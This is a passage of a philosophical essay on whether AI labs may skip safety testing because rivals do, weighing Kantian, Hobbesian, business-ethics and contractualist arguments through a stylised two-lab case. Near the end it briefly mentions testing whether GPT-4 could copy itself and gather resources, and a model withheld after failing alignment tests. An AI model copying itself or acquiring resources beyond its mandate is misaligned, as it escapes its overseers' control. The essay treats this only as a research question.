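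Customers who wrongly believe that a lab has tested its model are in the lender's position. The lab takes their money and may also rely on them, without their knowledge, to find the faults that its own testers would have found. If the lab clearly disclosed that it had skipped the tests, and customers could easily go elsewhere, they could agree to the risk. A general warning that AI models make mistakes would not be enough, because it would not tell them which tests the lab had skipped.

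Kleingeld proposes a different standard, under which using people permissibly depends on their actual consent and on the agent's attitude to it. Wieland recounts her example of a dictator who performs dangerous medical experiments on people. One victim consents because he believes the research will do enormous good. The dictator still wrongs him, because the dictator would have gone ahead without his consent. By the same reasoning, the fact that an enthusiast would welcome an untested model does not excuse a lab that would have released it to him whatever he thought.

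The argument is weaker for people who never use the model. If criminals use it to attack a hospital's computers, the patients neither knew of the risk nor had any power over it, so they could not have assented to it. But the lab did not *use* the patients, since it would have made just as much money if they had not existed. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* observes that, on Kleingeld's reading, the ban on treating people merely as means covers only those whom we use. It argues that the requirement to treat people as ends would then have the same limit, so we would have no positive duties to anyone else, and it proposes rewording the formula to avoid this.

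For bystanders, the requirement to treat people as ends is therefore a better basis for a duty to test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, humanity is an end partly in the sense that it limits what others may do in pursuit of their own aims. A lab can violate that limit without gaining anything from the people it endangers. The requirement also helps in judging the maxim of skipping tests because rivals skip them. Korsgaard argues that a lie told to a would-be murderer can pass the universal-law tests because the murderer created the situation through his own deception. Lab B may have put itself in a similar position by skipping its tests, but the hospital's patients have not.

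The Formula of Humanity cannot forbid every risk imposed on people without their consent. That would rule out driving, and it would rule out releasing even a tested model, which in the two-lab case has a 1% chance of seriously harming outsiders. The formula also does not specify how large a risk must be to count as disrespectful. It does distinguish a lab that lets other people's safety limit how fast it competes from one that sets its release date by looking only at its rivals. Even if both labs released equally dangerous models, because the first tested carefully but was unlucky in what it missed, only the second would have failed to treat the people at risk as ends.

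## Does a rival's failure to test justify or excuse the same failure?

A lab whose rival has skipped its tests can appeal to an argument that the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made in *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes held that reason supplies "laws of nature", which would let people live in peace if they all followed them. These laws always bind *in foro interno*, in a person's conscience, so everyone must want to see them kept. But they do not always bind *in foro externo*, in outward action. Hobbes thought that nobody has a duty to keep them where nobody else does, because anyone who did would become "prey to others" and bring about his own "certain ruin".

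Hobbes did not extend this exemption to people who have good assurance that others will keep the laws. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, add that the danger must threaten a person's vital interests, meaning whatever he needs to survive and have a life worth living, so breaking a rule just to get ahead does not qualify. On their reading, the exemption can apply when a person has no assurance that others will keep the laws, even if they have not broken them yet.

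Lab A might claim to be in this position because it cannot see whether Lab B tests. It would still have to show that eight weeks of testing threatened it with something like ruin. Hobbes's exemption also does not settle whom a person may endanger to protect himself, and when a lab skips tests, outsiders bear most of the risk.

### Following a rival in self-defence

Kavka, in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983), applies Hobbes's idea to business. He calls a violation offensive if the aim is to gain an advantage over people who keep the rule, and defensive if the aim is to avoid the disadvantage of keeping a rule that others break. Offensive violations are wrong, but defensive ones are sometimes permissible. He imagines two rivals in a stalled lift who draw guns because each has heard from a usually reliable source that the other means to kill him. Pointing a loaded gun at someone is normally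 wrong, but each man may keep his gun up as long as the other does.

Kavka's business example is a manufacturer who has staked his life's work, and that of many loyal employees, on a contract to sell widgets to a foreign government. Corrupt officials take power and demand bribes, which competitors from other countries regularly pay. The manufacturer cannot restrain those competitors, his refusal would not make the foreign government less corrupt, and his own country does not forbid foreign bribery. Kavka thinks it is morally permissible for him to pay.

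A real example comes from Italy, where companies used to report 30 to 70% less profit than they made, and the tax authorities treated the reported figure as an opening bid. The manager of an American bank's subsidiary insisted on reporting the true profit, so the subsidiary paid more than its fair share of tax. Kavka admires the manager's honesty but denies that morality required it.

Kavka holds that defensive violations are permissible only under four conditions, the first two of which come from Hobbes. First, there must be no effective legal authority to stop the competitors. Second, the firm must be vulnerable, since a company that dominates its field cannot plausibly say that it must copy its rivals to survive. Third, the vital interests of the firm's owners or employees must depend on its survival, because Kavka thinks a corporation has no significant right to survive for its own sake.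 Fourth, those interests must outweigh the harm to bystanders and the harm and unfairness to competitors who still keep the rule.

The fourth condition matters most for testing. In the lift, each gun endangers only the other gunman, and the widget maker's bribe mainly hurts companies that were offering bribes themselves. Kavka thinks that if the lift were full of children who might die in a shootout, it would be highly debatable whether either man could keep pointing his gun. He also considers Company X, which wants to advertise a dangerous product deceptively because an unscrupulous competitor threatens its business. X's owners and employees might survive its collapse, legal action against the competitor might work, and the deception would harm both consumers and an honest third company. No single condition clearly settles the case, but he concludes that together they make the deception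 wrong.

Kavka does not discuss AI, but Company X closely resembles a lab that skips safety tests. Where testing is voluntary, no legal authority will stop Lab B from skipping it, so Lab A meets the first condition. Whether Lab A meets the second condition depends on its size and cash. It is doubtful that it meets the third, since people who can build advanced AI models can presumably find other work. It does not meet the fourth if an untested model could do grave harm, because the people at risk have not skipped any tests themselves.

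Skipping tests would also be unfair to any lab that was still testing. A company that cheats to protect itself from cheaters also takes advantage of everyone who has not cheated, and if enough companies do this, the rule collapses. Kavka therefore argues that industry leaders have a special responsibility to follow the rules, because others are more likely to imitate them. A leading AI developer would have a stronger duty to keep testing than an obscure one, even if both faced the same careless rival.

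The philosopher Joseph Heath objects that the difference between offence and defence lies only in the agent's mind. According to Silver and Garofalo, he argues that each competitor sees its own violations as defensive and everyone else's as offensive, so the distinction makes them all feel entitled to cheat. The objection is serious for a lab that skips testing because rivals *might* skip it, since its managers can always persuade themselves that a rival is about to do so. It is weaker against Kavka's four conditions, because outsiders can check what the law requires, how vulnerable a company is and whom its product endangers without knowing what its managers think.

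### Who pays for self-protection

Hughes, who holds that some laws bind a business even if obeying them puts it out of business, gives an example that shows the problem with skipping safety testing because a rival does. A rancher cuts his costs by illegally grazing cattle on his neighbours' land, and his low prices hurt other ranchers. A neighbour who also raises cattle may perhaps respond by grazing them on the trespasser's land. But the other ranchers may not protect their sales by trespassing on the land of people who have done nothing wrong, because the burden would then fall on those people instead of the wrongdoer.

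Hughes accepts that a law-abiding firm suffers a real injustice when its competitors cheat. He argues that many theories of why people should obey the law cannot determine what the firm should do about it. According to one such theory, people who benefit from a shared scheme owe it to one another to accept its burdens. A firm whose competitors cheat must then either suffer unfairness or add to it, and the theory does not explain why the firm should choose to suffer it.

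His own answer starts from the fact that every business depends on premises, equipment and money, and expects other people to respect its rights to them. Those rights come largely from law. Suppose a firm evades tax because its competitors do. Its principle is to break laws that allocate resources whenever obeying them would make it a victim of unfairness. If members of the public adopted the same principle, they could shoplift from the firm because it evades tax. The firm cannot accept that, so it may not act on the principle itself.

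This argument covers laws that directly determine who may use money or physical resources, including those on property, tax, air pollution and overtime pay. A firm must obey them even if it fails as a result, and even if the act they forbid would be harmless without the law. Weak enforcement does not remove this duty, since full enforcement might be impossible, too expensive or too invasive of privacy. Hughes blames the injustice on the competitors who break the law.

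The argument does not apply to some useful laws. When one removal company ignores a one-hour parking limit to deliver faster, its competitors may do the same if obeying the limit would put them out of business or make them lose a large share of the market. They need places to park, but not the fairest and most efficient parking system possible, so they can consistently accept that others will ignore the limit too.

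Safety rules are different because everyone needs to know what precautions to expect from other people, and general moral principles do not always specify those precautions. Hughes therefore holds that, whatever their competitors do, firms must obey safety regulations and tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful injury.

Hughes does not write about AI developers, so applying his argument to them is an inference. If a binding law such as the European Union's AI Act requires a lab to run a safety evaluation, his argument implies that the lab must run it even if its rivals ignore the law and the delay ruins the lab. The argument gives less direct support for a duty to test where testing is voluntary, because it concerns the duty to obey existing laws.

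Despite that gap, voluntary safety tests differ from parking limits, because a town can reasonably choose to have no parking limits but nobody can reasonably do without protection from serious injury. Hughes also notes that when a law merely restates an existing duty, the weight of that duty determines whether people may ever break the law. Endangering strangers is wrong even without regulation. Regulation specifies more precisely how much care is enough, so without it Lab A has more room to argue that five weeks of testing would be enough instead of eight. Lab B's decision not to test isn't evidence that either length is the right one.

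Outsiders carry the additional three percentage points of risk while Lab A keeps the revenue. A lab might object that an untested model will probably hurt nobody, whereas trespassing cattle are certain to eat the neighbours' grass. That difference affects how serious the wrong is, but not who bears the risk.

Lab A has other possible responses, which would put the burden on Lab B or on itself. Hughes suggests that law-abiding firms can sue a cheating competitor, press for stricter enforcement, persuade customers to boycott it, cut other costs or produce on a smaller scale. Lab A could also advertise that it tests and Lab B does not, or release a less capable model that needs fewer tests. These measures may fail, but a lab that has not considered them cannot yet say that it has to skip testing.

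Hughes allows two exceptions to the duty to obey. Workers who could not survive if they paid their taxes need not pay them, and a company may follow an accepted custom that has replaced the written law, as in the Italian tax system. An AI developer could try to use the second exception by arguing that skipping safety tests has become normal in the industry, but common behaviour counts as a custom only if the community at large thinks it acceptable. Labs therefore cannot abolish a safety norm just by all breaking it, because the people it protects would have to give it up too.

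### Kantian ethics among wrongdoers

Kant often seems to describe how people should act in a world where others also do their duty. Nonideal theory considers what people should do when they cannot assume that others will. Doyle (2010), in *Kantian nonideal theory and nuclear proliferation*, credits this understanding of nonideal theory to John Rawls and Tamar Schapiro. If Kantian nonideal theory relaxes people's duties towards everyone once someone has broken the rules, it could give a lab more room to skip testing when its rivals do.

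Korsgaard, whom Doyle quotes, interprets Kant's ethics as a "double-level theory". On her reading, the Formula of Humanity describes the ideal that should govern daily life, but people confronted with evil may have to depart from it to secure as much justice as they can. The Formula of Universal Law sets the limit beyond which no compromise is allowed. Lying to a would-be murderer violates the Formula of Humanity but stays within that limit.

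Korsgaard's account gives a lab some freedom in dealing with a rival but little in dealing with the public. Lab A might be justified in hiding its release date from a rival trying to exploit it, although it would normally owe competitors more candour. Skipping tests is harder to defend, because the maxim of skipping when rivals skip probably fails the Formula of Universal Law wherever serious harm is possible, and Korsgaard allows no exceptions to that formula.

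Doyle reads Kant as allowing a person to lie in self-defence if a criminal is using force against her, would use what is rightfully hers against her, and cannot be stopped by her silence. Such a lie puts everyone's rights at some risk, since people depend on one another's honesty, but Doyle distinguishes putting rights at risk from violating them. He concludes from these cases that self-defence must stay within the bounds of reciprocity set by the wrongdoer's offence.

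Doyle then applies the rule to a state that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. He allows the state to acquire them if a rival credibly threatens its existence and no nuclear-armed ally protects it. It may threaten the rival's military forces and carry out the threat, unless this would lead to attacks on cities or massive harm to civilians. He also allows it to bluff, though with more reservations. If the rival destroys one of its industrial centres, however, it may not destroy one of the rival's in return. Such retaliation might restore deterrence, but nobody could will the indiscriminate destruction of human life as a universal law.

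An AI lab could find only limited support in this for skipping safety tests. Doyle permits a state to acquire weapons that put innocent people at risk, even if doing so breaks a promise, and skipping tests also imposes a risk without making harm certain. But the state's weapons are meant to protect its people's lives by deterring an attack it fears, while Lab A is protecting a business, and releasing an untested model does nothing to prevent harm from Lab B's.

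Lab A might reply that skipping tests deters its rival from skipping them. In the repeated game, the threat to skip if a rival skips can keep both labs testing. Doyle's ban on strict nuclear reciprocity suggests that Lab A would be wrong to carry out that threat, because doing so would mostly harm the public, just as destroying an industrial centre harms the people who live there. His partial permission to bluff might allow the lab to *threaten* to skip without meaning it, but the bluff could backfire. In the assurance game, a rival that believed the threat would have less reason to test.

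### When everyone does it

In *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?*, Green (1991) proposes five conditions under which the fact that bad conduct is widespread can justify joining in. All five are prima facie, meaning that other moral considerations could still override them. The table restates them and applies them to two versions of Lab A. The giant lab has other profitable products and plenty of cash. The small lab has six weeks' cash and will close before the eight weeks of testing are over. In both versions, Lab B has already skipped its tests.

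| Condition | Giant lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Refraining would unavoidably cause serious harm to the agent or to people it is responsible for | Fails: it loses some sales | Holds if no loan, buyer or smaller launch could save it |
| The conduct does not harm others out of proportion to the harm it avoids | Fails | Fails if the model could kill people |
| The conduct would not encourage others to do wrong | Fails: others copy leaders | Doubtful: other struggling labs could claim the same permission |
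| Refraining would not discourage others from the conduct | Doubtful: its example may make testing normal | Probably holds |
| Refraining would lead to even worse harm to others | Fails without evidence that a more careless rival would win | Fails without the same evidence |

The small lab's best argument comes from the first condition. Green calls harm "unavoidable" when a reasonable and impartial comparison of the alternatives finds no better way out. Closure would still be unavoidable in this sense if the lab could prevent it only by a step that would ruin it more thoroughly, but not if the lab could prevent it by selling a minority stake to an investor. Hughes warns that managers may deceive themselves on this point and wrongly conclude that an honest firm cannot survive.

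Even a lab that really faces closure has trouble meeting the second condition. Suppose a serious failure of its model would kill 100 people, and skipping the tests raises the chance of that failure by three percentage points. Skipping them would then cause an average of three additional deaths. The loss of a company and its employees' jobs does not seem comparable. If the worst likely failure were a temporary loss of service to other businesses, closure could be the greater harm, and a small lab might have a real justification. Whether a lab meets this condition therefore depends on which failures the tests are meant to detect.

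For the third and fourth conditions, Green considers both the immediate effects of an act and what would happen if the conduct became publicly known and served as a rule for everyone. This matters for the small lab because its release might pass unnoticed. People would notice a public rule that let any lab close to bankruptcy skip its tests, and the rule would put pressure on labs that were slightly less desperate. The thought experiment is unnecessary for the giant lab because customers and rivals are already watching it.

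If the labs are in an assurance game, the giant's decision to test could discourage Lab B from skipping tests next time. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, that decision might lead customers to expect tests from every supplier.

Green associates the fifth condition with the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose leaders argued that their complicity prevented something worse. He accepts the logic of this argument but notes that it usually proved factually wrong. He also holds that the third and fourth conditions still apply alongside the fifth, because someone who gives in to a threat of worse harm may invite others to make similar threats.

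In his reply, *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), the philosopher Richard De George points out that "everybody does it" does not usually justify an otherwise immoral act. Children try this argument on their parents without success, and business people try it when they pay bribes abroad. In the Bible, Abraham asks God to spare Sodom and Gomorrah if ten just men live there, but he does not argue that people are just because they do what everyone else does.

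Green's answer, *Everyone's Doing It* (1991), refers to his own interpretation of the Formula of Universal Law as a metaphor about legislation. This metaphor suggests a way to meet De George's objection. A lawmaker would have no reason to permit an act just because it was common, but might have reason to permit it in circumstances created by its being common. Green's five conditions concern the harm that would follow from doing the act or refraining from it. Other people's behaviour can change that harm, but none of the conditions depends simply on how many people do the act.

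In the Italian tax case, the common practice removes much of what makes understating profits wrong. The authorities assume that every company does it, so a low figure deceives nobody and an honest one leads to an unfairly large bill. Lab B's failure to test has no similar effect in the two-lab case. Lab A's untested model has a 4% chance of seriously harming outsiders whether or not Lab B has tested its own, and the outsiders have not changed their behavior to protect themselves. De George's point therefore holds for skipping tests even if Green is right about taxes. The exception would be if Lab B's model had already created exactly the same danger, so that Lab A's tests no longer protected anyone.

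### When pressure reduces blame

A lab that cannot justify skipping safety testing may still have an excuse. Silver and Garofalo introduce this question with testimony from Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, about the reckless property lending that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Gleeson told an Irish parliamentary inquiry in 2015 that no bank could stop a bubble. If his own had stopped lending, he said, competitors would have supplied its customers within a week, "with glee". Silver and Garofalo observe that he answered for the bank's conduct by pointing to competition, without quite admitting wrongdoing or quite asking for an excuse.

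On one view, an excuse works by blocking an inference. People normally conclude from a wrongful act that the agent had ill will or too little regard for the victim. If Jill puts poison in Mary's tea from a bag that someone else had labelled "sugar", nobody can draw that conclusion about Jill. Competition could excuse a firm in the same way if it showed that the firm cared about the people it endangered but could not reasonably have acted otherwise.

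Silver and Garofalo use Hobbes to derive two conditions for such an excuse. The agent must lack assurance that others will keep the norms that protect it, and it must need to break a norm to avoid a setback that would leave it unlikely to secure its vital interests.

Silver and Garofalo argue that managers and employees rarely meet these conditions. In countries with working courts and reasonable welfare provision, people can lose a job or an investment without losing what they need for a decent life. An employee whose boss tells her to skip the tests or lose her job may have an excuse, but on grounds of duress rather than market competition. Silver and Garofalo disagree with Kavka, who would let the widget maker protect his life's work, because they think that counting a company's success as one of its owner's vital interests stretches the idea too far.

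Firms come closer to Hobbes's state of nature. Governments protect them from theft and fraud but deliberately let competitors ruin them. Silver and Garofalo compare the market to a fight for survival that a government stages for public entertainment. Rules against forming teams would not make the fighters safer. But a firm can claim the excuse for itself only if it is a moral agent, distinct from the people in it, and its survival matters morally. Many philosophers deny that firms are such agents, and most of those who accept it deny that a firm's survival matters morally.

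For those who accept both, Silver and Garofalo limit the excuse using the idea of competitive disadvantage from management research. A firm has an excuse if a reasonable management team would have seen no less harmful way to avoid a substantial net disadvantage. The firm has to demonstrate this, so "everyone else is doing it" is not enough. The excuse is not available to monopolies, firms that their governments actively protect, or firms that have shaped regulation in their own favour.

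Like Hobbes's exemption, and unlike Kavka's defence of defensive violations, this excuse does not require that a rival has already broken the rule. If moving first brings a demonstrable advantage, a firm might have an excuse for being the first to adopt a harmful practice. Lab A could then claim an excuse for skipping testing on suspicion alone. The argument is weakest where it treats a competitive disadvantage as a threat to survival. Amodei has remarked that the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which implies that they regularly fall behind one another, and they have survived it.

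The two conditions also leave out how much harm the firm does to others, which fits poorly with Silver and Garofalo's own account of how excuses work. Heavy pressure may show that a firm that briefly polluted a stream did not despise the people downstream, but it is much weaker evidence of proper regard when a lab knowingly quadruples a risk of serious harm. Kavka is more careful and thinks an excuse, or a lighter punishment, may be appropriate when a violator has a great deal at stake and the harm to others only barely outweighs it.

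A lab's other conduct can also be evidence of its regard for outsiders. For Hobbes, people whom danger excuses from following the laws of nature must still want to follow them. A lab that sincerely wanted to test would run whatever tests it could afford, tell customers which ones it had omitted, limit access to the model and finish the work as soon as it had the money. A lab that skipped every test and announced a record launch would have a hard time claiming that only its rivals had kept it from testing. Heath would demand more, since he excuses only firms that have lobbied for rules to prevent the wrongdoing.

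Well-funded developers do not seem to qualify, at least for delays of several weeks. In 2026 OpenAI withheld a model that had fallen short in alignment tests, and Anthropic postponed training by at least six weeks. Both companies went on competing. The examples are imperfect, because neither company was holding back while knowing that a rival had skipped comparable tests, but they make it hard for a company of that size to argue that an eight-week delay would destroy it. A well-funded developer with heavy debts and impatient investors might still be more fragile than it looks, but it would have to produce figures to show this.

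The small lab that will run out of money in six weeks has a better claim to sympathy, but Silver and Garofalo's theory offers it little help. Most philosophers who treat companies as moral agents apply the idea only to organisations with many employees or complex decision-making procedures. A start-up with a dozen staff is too small to have responsibilities separate from theirs. Its founders would have to plead as individuals that they were frightened, exhausted and about to lose years of work. People commonly accept that such pleas reduce blame somewhat, though less so as the danger to others grows.

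Some critics may also lack the standing to blame a lab, even if it has no excuse. Silver and Garofalo suggest that people are being hypocritical if they blame a lab when they would probably have done the same in its place. They add that a society that creates and benefits from fierce competition shares responsibility for the results. Rival developers and enthusiastic investors might therefore need to be cautious about condemning Lab A. A hospital patient harmed in an attack that used Lab A's model would have no such reason for caution. On Silver and Garofalo's view, a firm with a valid excuse could still owe its victims compensation, and the managers who carried out its policy could not use the firm's excuse as their own.

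## Could the people put at risk reasonably reject a principle that allows skipping?

Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone affected. Its best-known version comes from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) by T. M. Scanlon, who devised the tennis-court example. Scanlon asks what the developer could justify to each person who has to live with its principle, including people who never use its model, whereas Kant asks what the developer can will.

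### How contractualists test a principle

A person can object to a principle only on her own behalf. Her objection is stronger the more the principle would burden her, but she must also consider what the alternatives would do to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, she cannot reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would put a greater burden on someone else. Her objection counts even if she never voices it. It depends on what people in her position generally have reason to want, so one enthusiast's willingness to accept any risk is not enough to justify the principle.

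Contractualists traditionally compare complaints one by one rather than adding them up. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives the example of a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but doing so will make its passengers late. However many passengers there are, it seems wrong to let the man die, because none of them would lose anything comparable to a life. Similarly, the complaints of a million customers who would each like a model eight weeks sooner cannot together outweigh one death.

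In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) now thinks he was wrong to compare one person's complaint only with one other person's. Someone rejecting a principle must consider the reasons of everyone on the other side, and those reasons can add up. He still holds that trivial interests may be irrelevant when someone faces great pain. The change therefore does not help the impatient customers, but it matters when many people face grave harm.

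The principle in question allows a developer to skip safety tests when its rivals might skip theirs. The main alternative requires a developer to run the tests it has good reason to run, whatever its rivals do.

### Who has a complaint

Users of the model would get it sooner but would also bear some of the risk. Their complaint against skipping is weaker if the lab tells them which tests it omitted and they can easily wait. The encyclopedia gives the example of city officials who must remove hazardous waste and warn residents to stay indoors. A resident who climbs over the barriers out of curiosity has little to complain about. But the officials had no safer option and took every reasonable precaution, whereas a lab that skips tests has omitted one.

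Bystanders cannot protect themselves by declining to use the model. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, debris from an aeroplane kills Jeb, an Amish farmer who wanted nothing to do with flying. A contractualist might answer that Jeb still benefits from living in a society where people may pursue their own goals, even at some small risk to others. That answer may justify releasing AI models, but it does not justify skipping the tests, just as Jeb's interest in a free society does not commit him to accepting uninspected aircraft.

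The lab's staff and investors have complaints against a duty to test. But most investors chose to risk their money and could have spread it among several companies, and most engineers can find other jobs. The founders of the small lab with six weeks' cash have a stronger complaint because they may lose years of work, though that is still a smaller loss than death.

Rival labs that do test would lose sales because of it, and they could also object that the principle is unfair. The encyclopedia describes a lawn that survives as long as 90% of people keep off it. People could reject a rule that let a privileged minority walk on the grass, even though the grass would survive. A careful lab could likewise reject a rule that lets the labs most suspicious of their competitors skip testing.

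Finally, some people would gain from an earlier release. If the model helps doctors diagnose a fatal illness, a patient might die during the eight weeks of testing, and her complaint could be as strong as any bystander's. It would support a principle that allows shorter tests when delay would lead to deaths, whether or not the lab has competitors. It might also support giving the model to hospitals first.

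### How much a risk counts

If skipping tests were certain to kill someone, that person's complaint would defeat the founders'. In the two-lab case, though, it only raises the chance of serious harm by three percentage points. How strong a complaint this gives each person depends on how the danger is spread. Suppose that a million people are exposed, and consider three versions of the case:

| | Added risk to each person | Average number of extra victims | Chance of at least one extra victim |
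|---|---|---|---|
| One event gravely harms 100 people, whom nobody can identify beforehand | 3 in a million | 3 | 3% |
| Each person independently faces the same small risk of grave harm | 3 in a million | 3 | 95% |
| One event kills everyone | 3 in 100 | 30,000 | 3% |

In the first version, each person's added risk is 0.03 × 100/1,000,000, or 0.000003. In the second version, each person faces the same added risk independently, so the chance of at least one extra victim is 1 − (1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000, or about 95%.

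On the *ex ante* view, the strength of a person's complaint depends on her prospects before the release, which are shown in the table's first column of figures. If the harm is death and she would otherwise live another 40 years, a risk of 3 in a million reduces her life expectancy by about an hour, while a risk of 3 in 100 reduces it by more than a year.

Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk* with an example that Rüger (2018) sets out and criticises in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. Suppose we cared only about one child, Ann, and valued full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The riskier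 vaccine would be worth 9.99 to her on average and the safer one 8. The same is true of every other child, so Frick thinks we can justify the riskier vaccine to each of them as the choice that was best for that child.

In the first two versions, a lab could say something similar to a keen user if early access was worth an hour of her life, but not to a bystander who gains nothing. Even so, the bystander's expected loss of an hour looks minor compared with the founders' certain loss of their company. Judged on a single release, the ex ante view therefore seems to let the desperate small lab skip its tests in those versions, but it forbids skipping in the third because nobody has to accept a 3% risk of death to save a stranger's business.

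An example from the encyclopedia suggests that the permission is a mistake. A hundred workers are in a field with one hidden mine. Only one person, Z, can disarm it, and doing so will give Z pneumonia. If Z refuses, one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia. Each worker has only a 1% chance of being injured, so each has an ex ante complaint a tenth as strong as Z's. If we compare only these complaints, Z may leave the mine in place. The founders of the small lab are in Z's position, except that they also created the risk.

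On the *ex post* view, the complaints that count are those of the people who turn out to suffer. Since nobody knows the outcome in advance, Curran discounts each complaint by how unlikely the harm is. In the two-lab case, someone whom testing would have saved therefore has a complaint at about 95% of full strength in the second version and 3% in the other two. The founders' loss is clearly the lesser complaint in the second version. It is probably the lesser complaint in the others too, because even on the *ex ante* view, each person in the third version has a complaint against death at 3% of full strength.

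Under Curran's method, a small risk of catastrophe counts for surprisingly little. She imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either treat ten dying patients or halve a one-in-a-million risk that AI will kill 100 million people. Halving the risk saves 50 lives on average, and if the risks to individuals were independent, Arthur could expect to save about that many. But the catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, so he would almost certainly save nobody, and the ten patients have much stronger complaints. By the same reasoning, Lab A could more easily justify a small chance of a disaster than scattered accidents that were almost certain to happen. This does little to justify skipping in the two-lab case, because three percentage points is 60,000 times the reduction Arthur could achieve. Curran herself is uneasy about the result. She thinks a plausible theory should at least permit people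 to work on catastrophic risks and should also support saving the man on the track, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

Other contractualists do not reduce ex post complaints. On the view Zameska uses, the full value of an outcome counts regardless of its probability. This would forbid skipping tests in all three versions of the case, but it would apparently also forbid releasing a *tested* model, which still has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. Curran makes a similar point about a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant. If we ignored how unlikely a crash was, no amount of convenience to passengers could justify the route. Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles add up harms under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risks.

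### Can a lab benefit from not knowing?

Rüger's main objection to the ex ante view is especially relevant to safety testing. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. He can shoot at the one weak box, killing Zeta, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with scars that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on the ex ante view you should let the unknown hostage die. Rüger cannot see why it should matter whether the glass is clear or opaque.

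A lab that skips its tests does not find out who its model puts at risk. Suppose the model can break into a program that only a few hospitals use. A test might reveal this, and patients at those hospitals would then have strong complaints against the release. Without the test, the same danger looks like a tiny risk to everyone, so the lab has weakened the complaints against the release by choosing not to test.

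Frick does allow some ignorance of this kind. He considers an expensive test that would identify the children whom a vaccine cannot help, and thinks doctors may skip it, given "justifiable limits" on what they can spend. A lab might claim that eight weeks exceeds such a limit, but it would have to justify the limit to everyone its AI model puts at risk. Many of those people gain nothing from the model's early release, whereas every child in Frick's example had good reason to want the vaccine.

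Some contractualists have tried to improve on both views. Bastian Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) proposes discounting people's complaints when the risk of harm is objective, but not when it reflects only our ignorance. The hospital patients would then keep strong complaints if the flaw already made harm to them certain. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. A lab would seem to owe an injured user more than the explanation that the release had been in her interest at the time.

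The ex ante case for skipping is also weaker because a principle covers every release. Scanlon points out that small burdens from many people's acts can add up to a large burden on one person. If 1,000 untested releases each added 3 in a million to everyone's risk of death, each person's total added risk would be about 3 in 1,000. Someone with 40 years left to live would lose 44 days on average. People also have reason to want what Scanlon, following Mill, calls security, which here means justified confidence that developers will not endanger them carelessly. Nobody could have that confidence if the mere possibility of a careless rival excused every developer from testing.

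The founders of the small lab could reply that losing their company is still worse than losing 44 days. But the proposed principle also excuses giant labs that would lose only some sales, so at best the founders have an argument for a much narrower exemption. The choice between the two views matters most for that exemption. If the danger to each person is tiny, a company close to ruin may have the stronger complaint ex ante, but the likely victim has the stronger complaint ex post.

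### Consent and tolerable risk

A principle can be impossible to reasonably reject even if nobody has agreed to it. Häggström thinks actual consent matters too. He accepts that informed consent, as doctors understand it, is hard to apply to technologies that affect everyone. Giving each person a veto would stop large projects and the technological progress that has made people richer, but without a veto, some people would bear the risk with no way to opt out. He therefore calls for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he wrote that nothing like this existed.

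Häggström does not demand zero risk. He discusses the "Faust parameter", computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson's figure is 2%, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give a figure but says his limit is well below the present risk, which he puts above 10%. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He takes that calculation seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous harm.

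In the third version of the two-lab case, a 2% limit on the risk of catastrophe per release would allow a tested model and forbid an untested one. But Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately, because the risks accumulate. A catastrophe becomes more likely than not after 69 releases at 1% each, or after 17 at 4%. Testing makes a large difference, but would not make an endless series of such releases tolerable.

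It is also hard to set one limit for everybody. In *Contractualism and risk preferences*, Scharding (2021) objects that people differ in their attitudes to risk, so some could reasonably reject a threshold that others would accept. Scharding proposes taking those preferences into account. Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2% risk does not show that someone who expects less from AI must accept it too.

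### If tests cannot show that a model is safe

Developers could also defend skipping tests by citing Häggström's criticism of present testing methods. If no available test can establish that a model is safe, outsiders seem to lose little when a lab skips the tests. Tests can still find particular dangers, but suppose the lab is right and eight weeks of testing would leave the risk at 4%.

Outsiders would then have no complaint about the missing tests, but they could still object to the release, because it would expose them to a 4% risk of serious harm that the lab did not know how to reduce. Häggström thinks that before developers release a model, they must convincingly show that the risk is small. A lab that says no test could show this admits that it cannot meet his standard, so it should wait.

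Inconclusive tests are useful to outsiders as well. Häggström recalls that physicists investigated whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but wanted more research, and the explosion went ahead. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and also called for more research. Häggström finds the similarity eerie. He can criticise OpenAI's decision to release GPT-4 partly because the company had looked into the danger and published its doubts. When a lab skips its tests, outsiders may not know what to object to.

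Testing can do harm if a pass falsely reassures a lab and leads it to release a model it would otherwise have held back. This is a good reason not to trust a pass too much, but it does not excuse a lab that intends to release its model without testing it.

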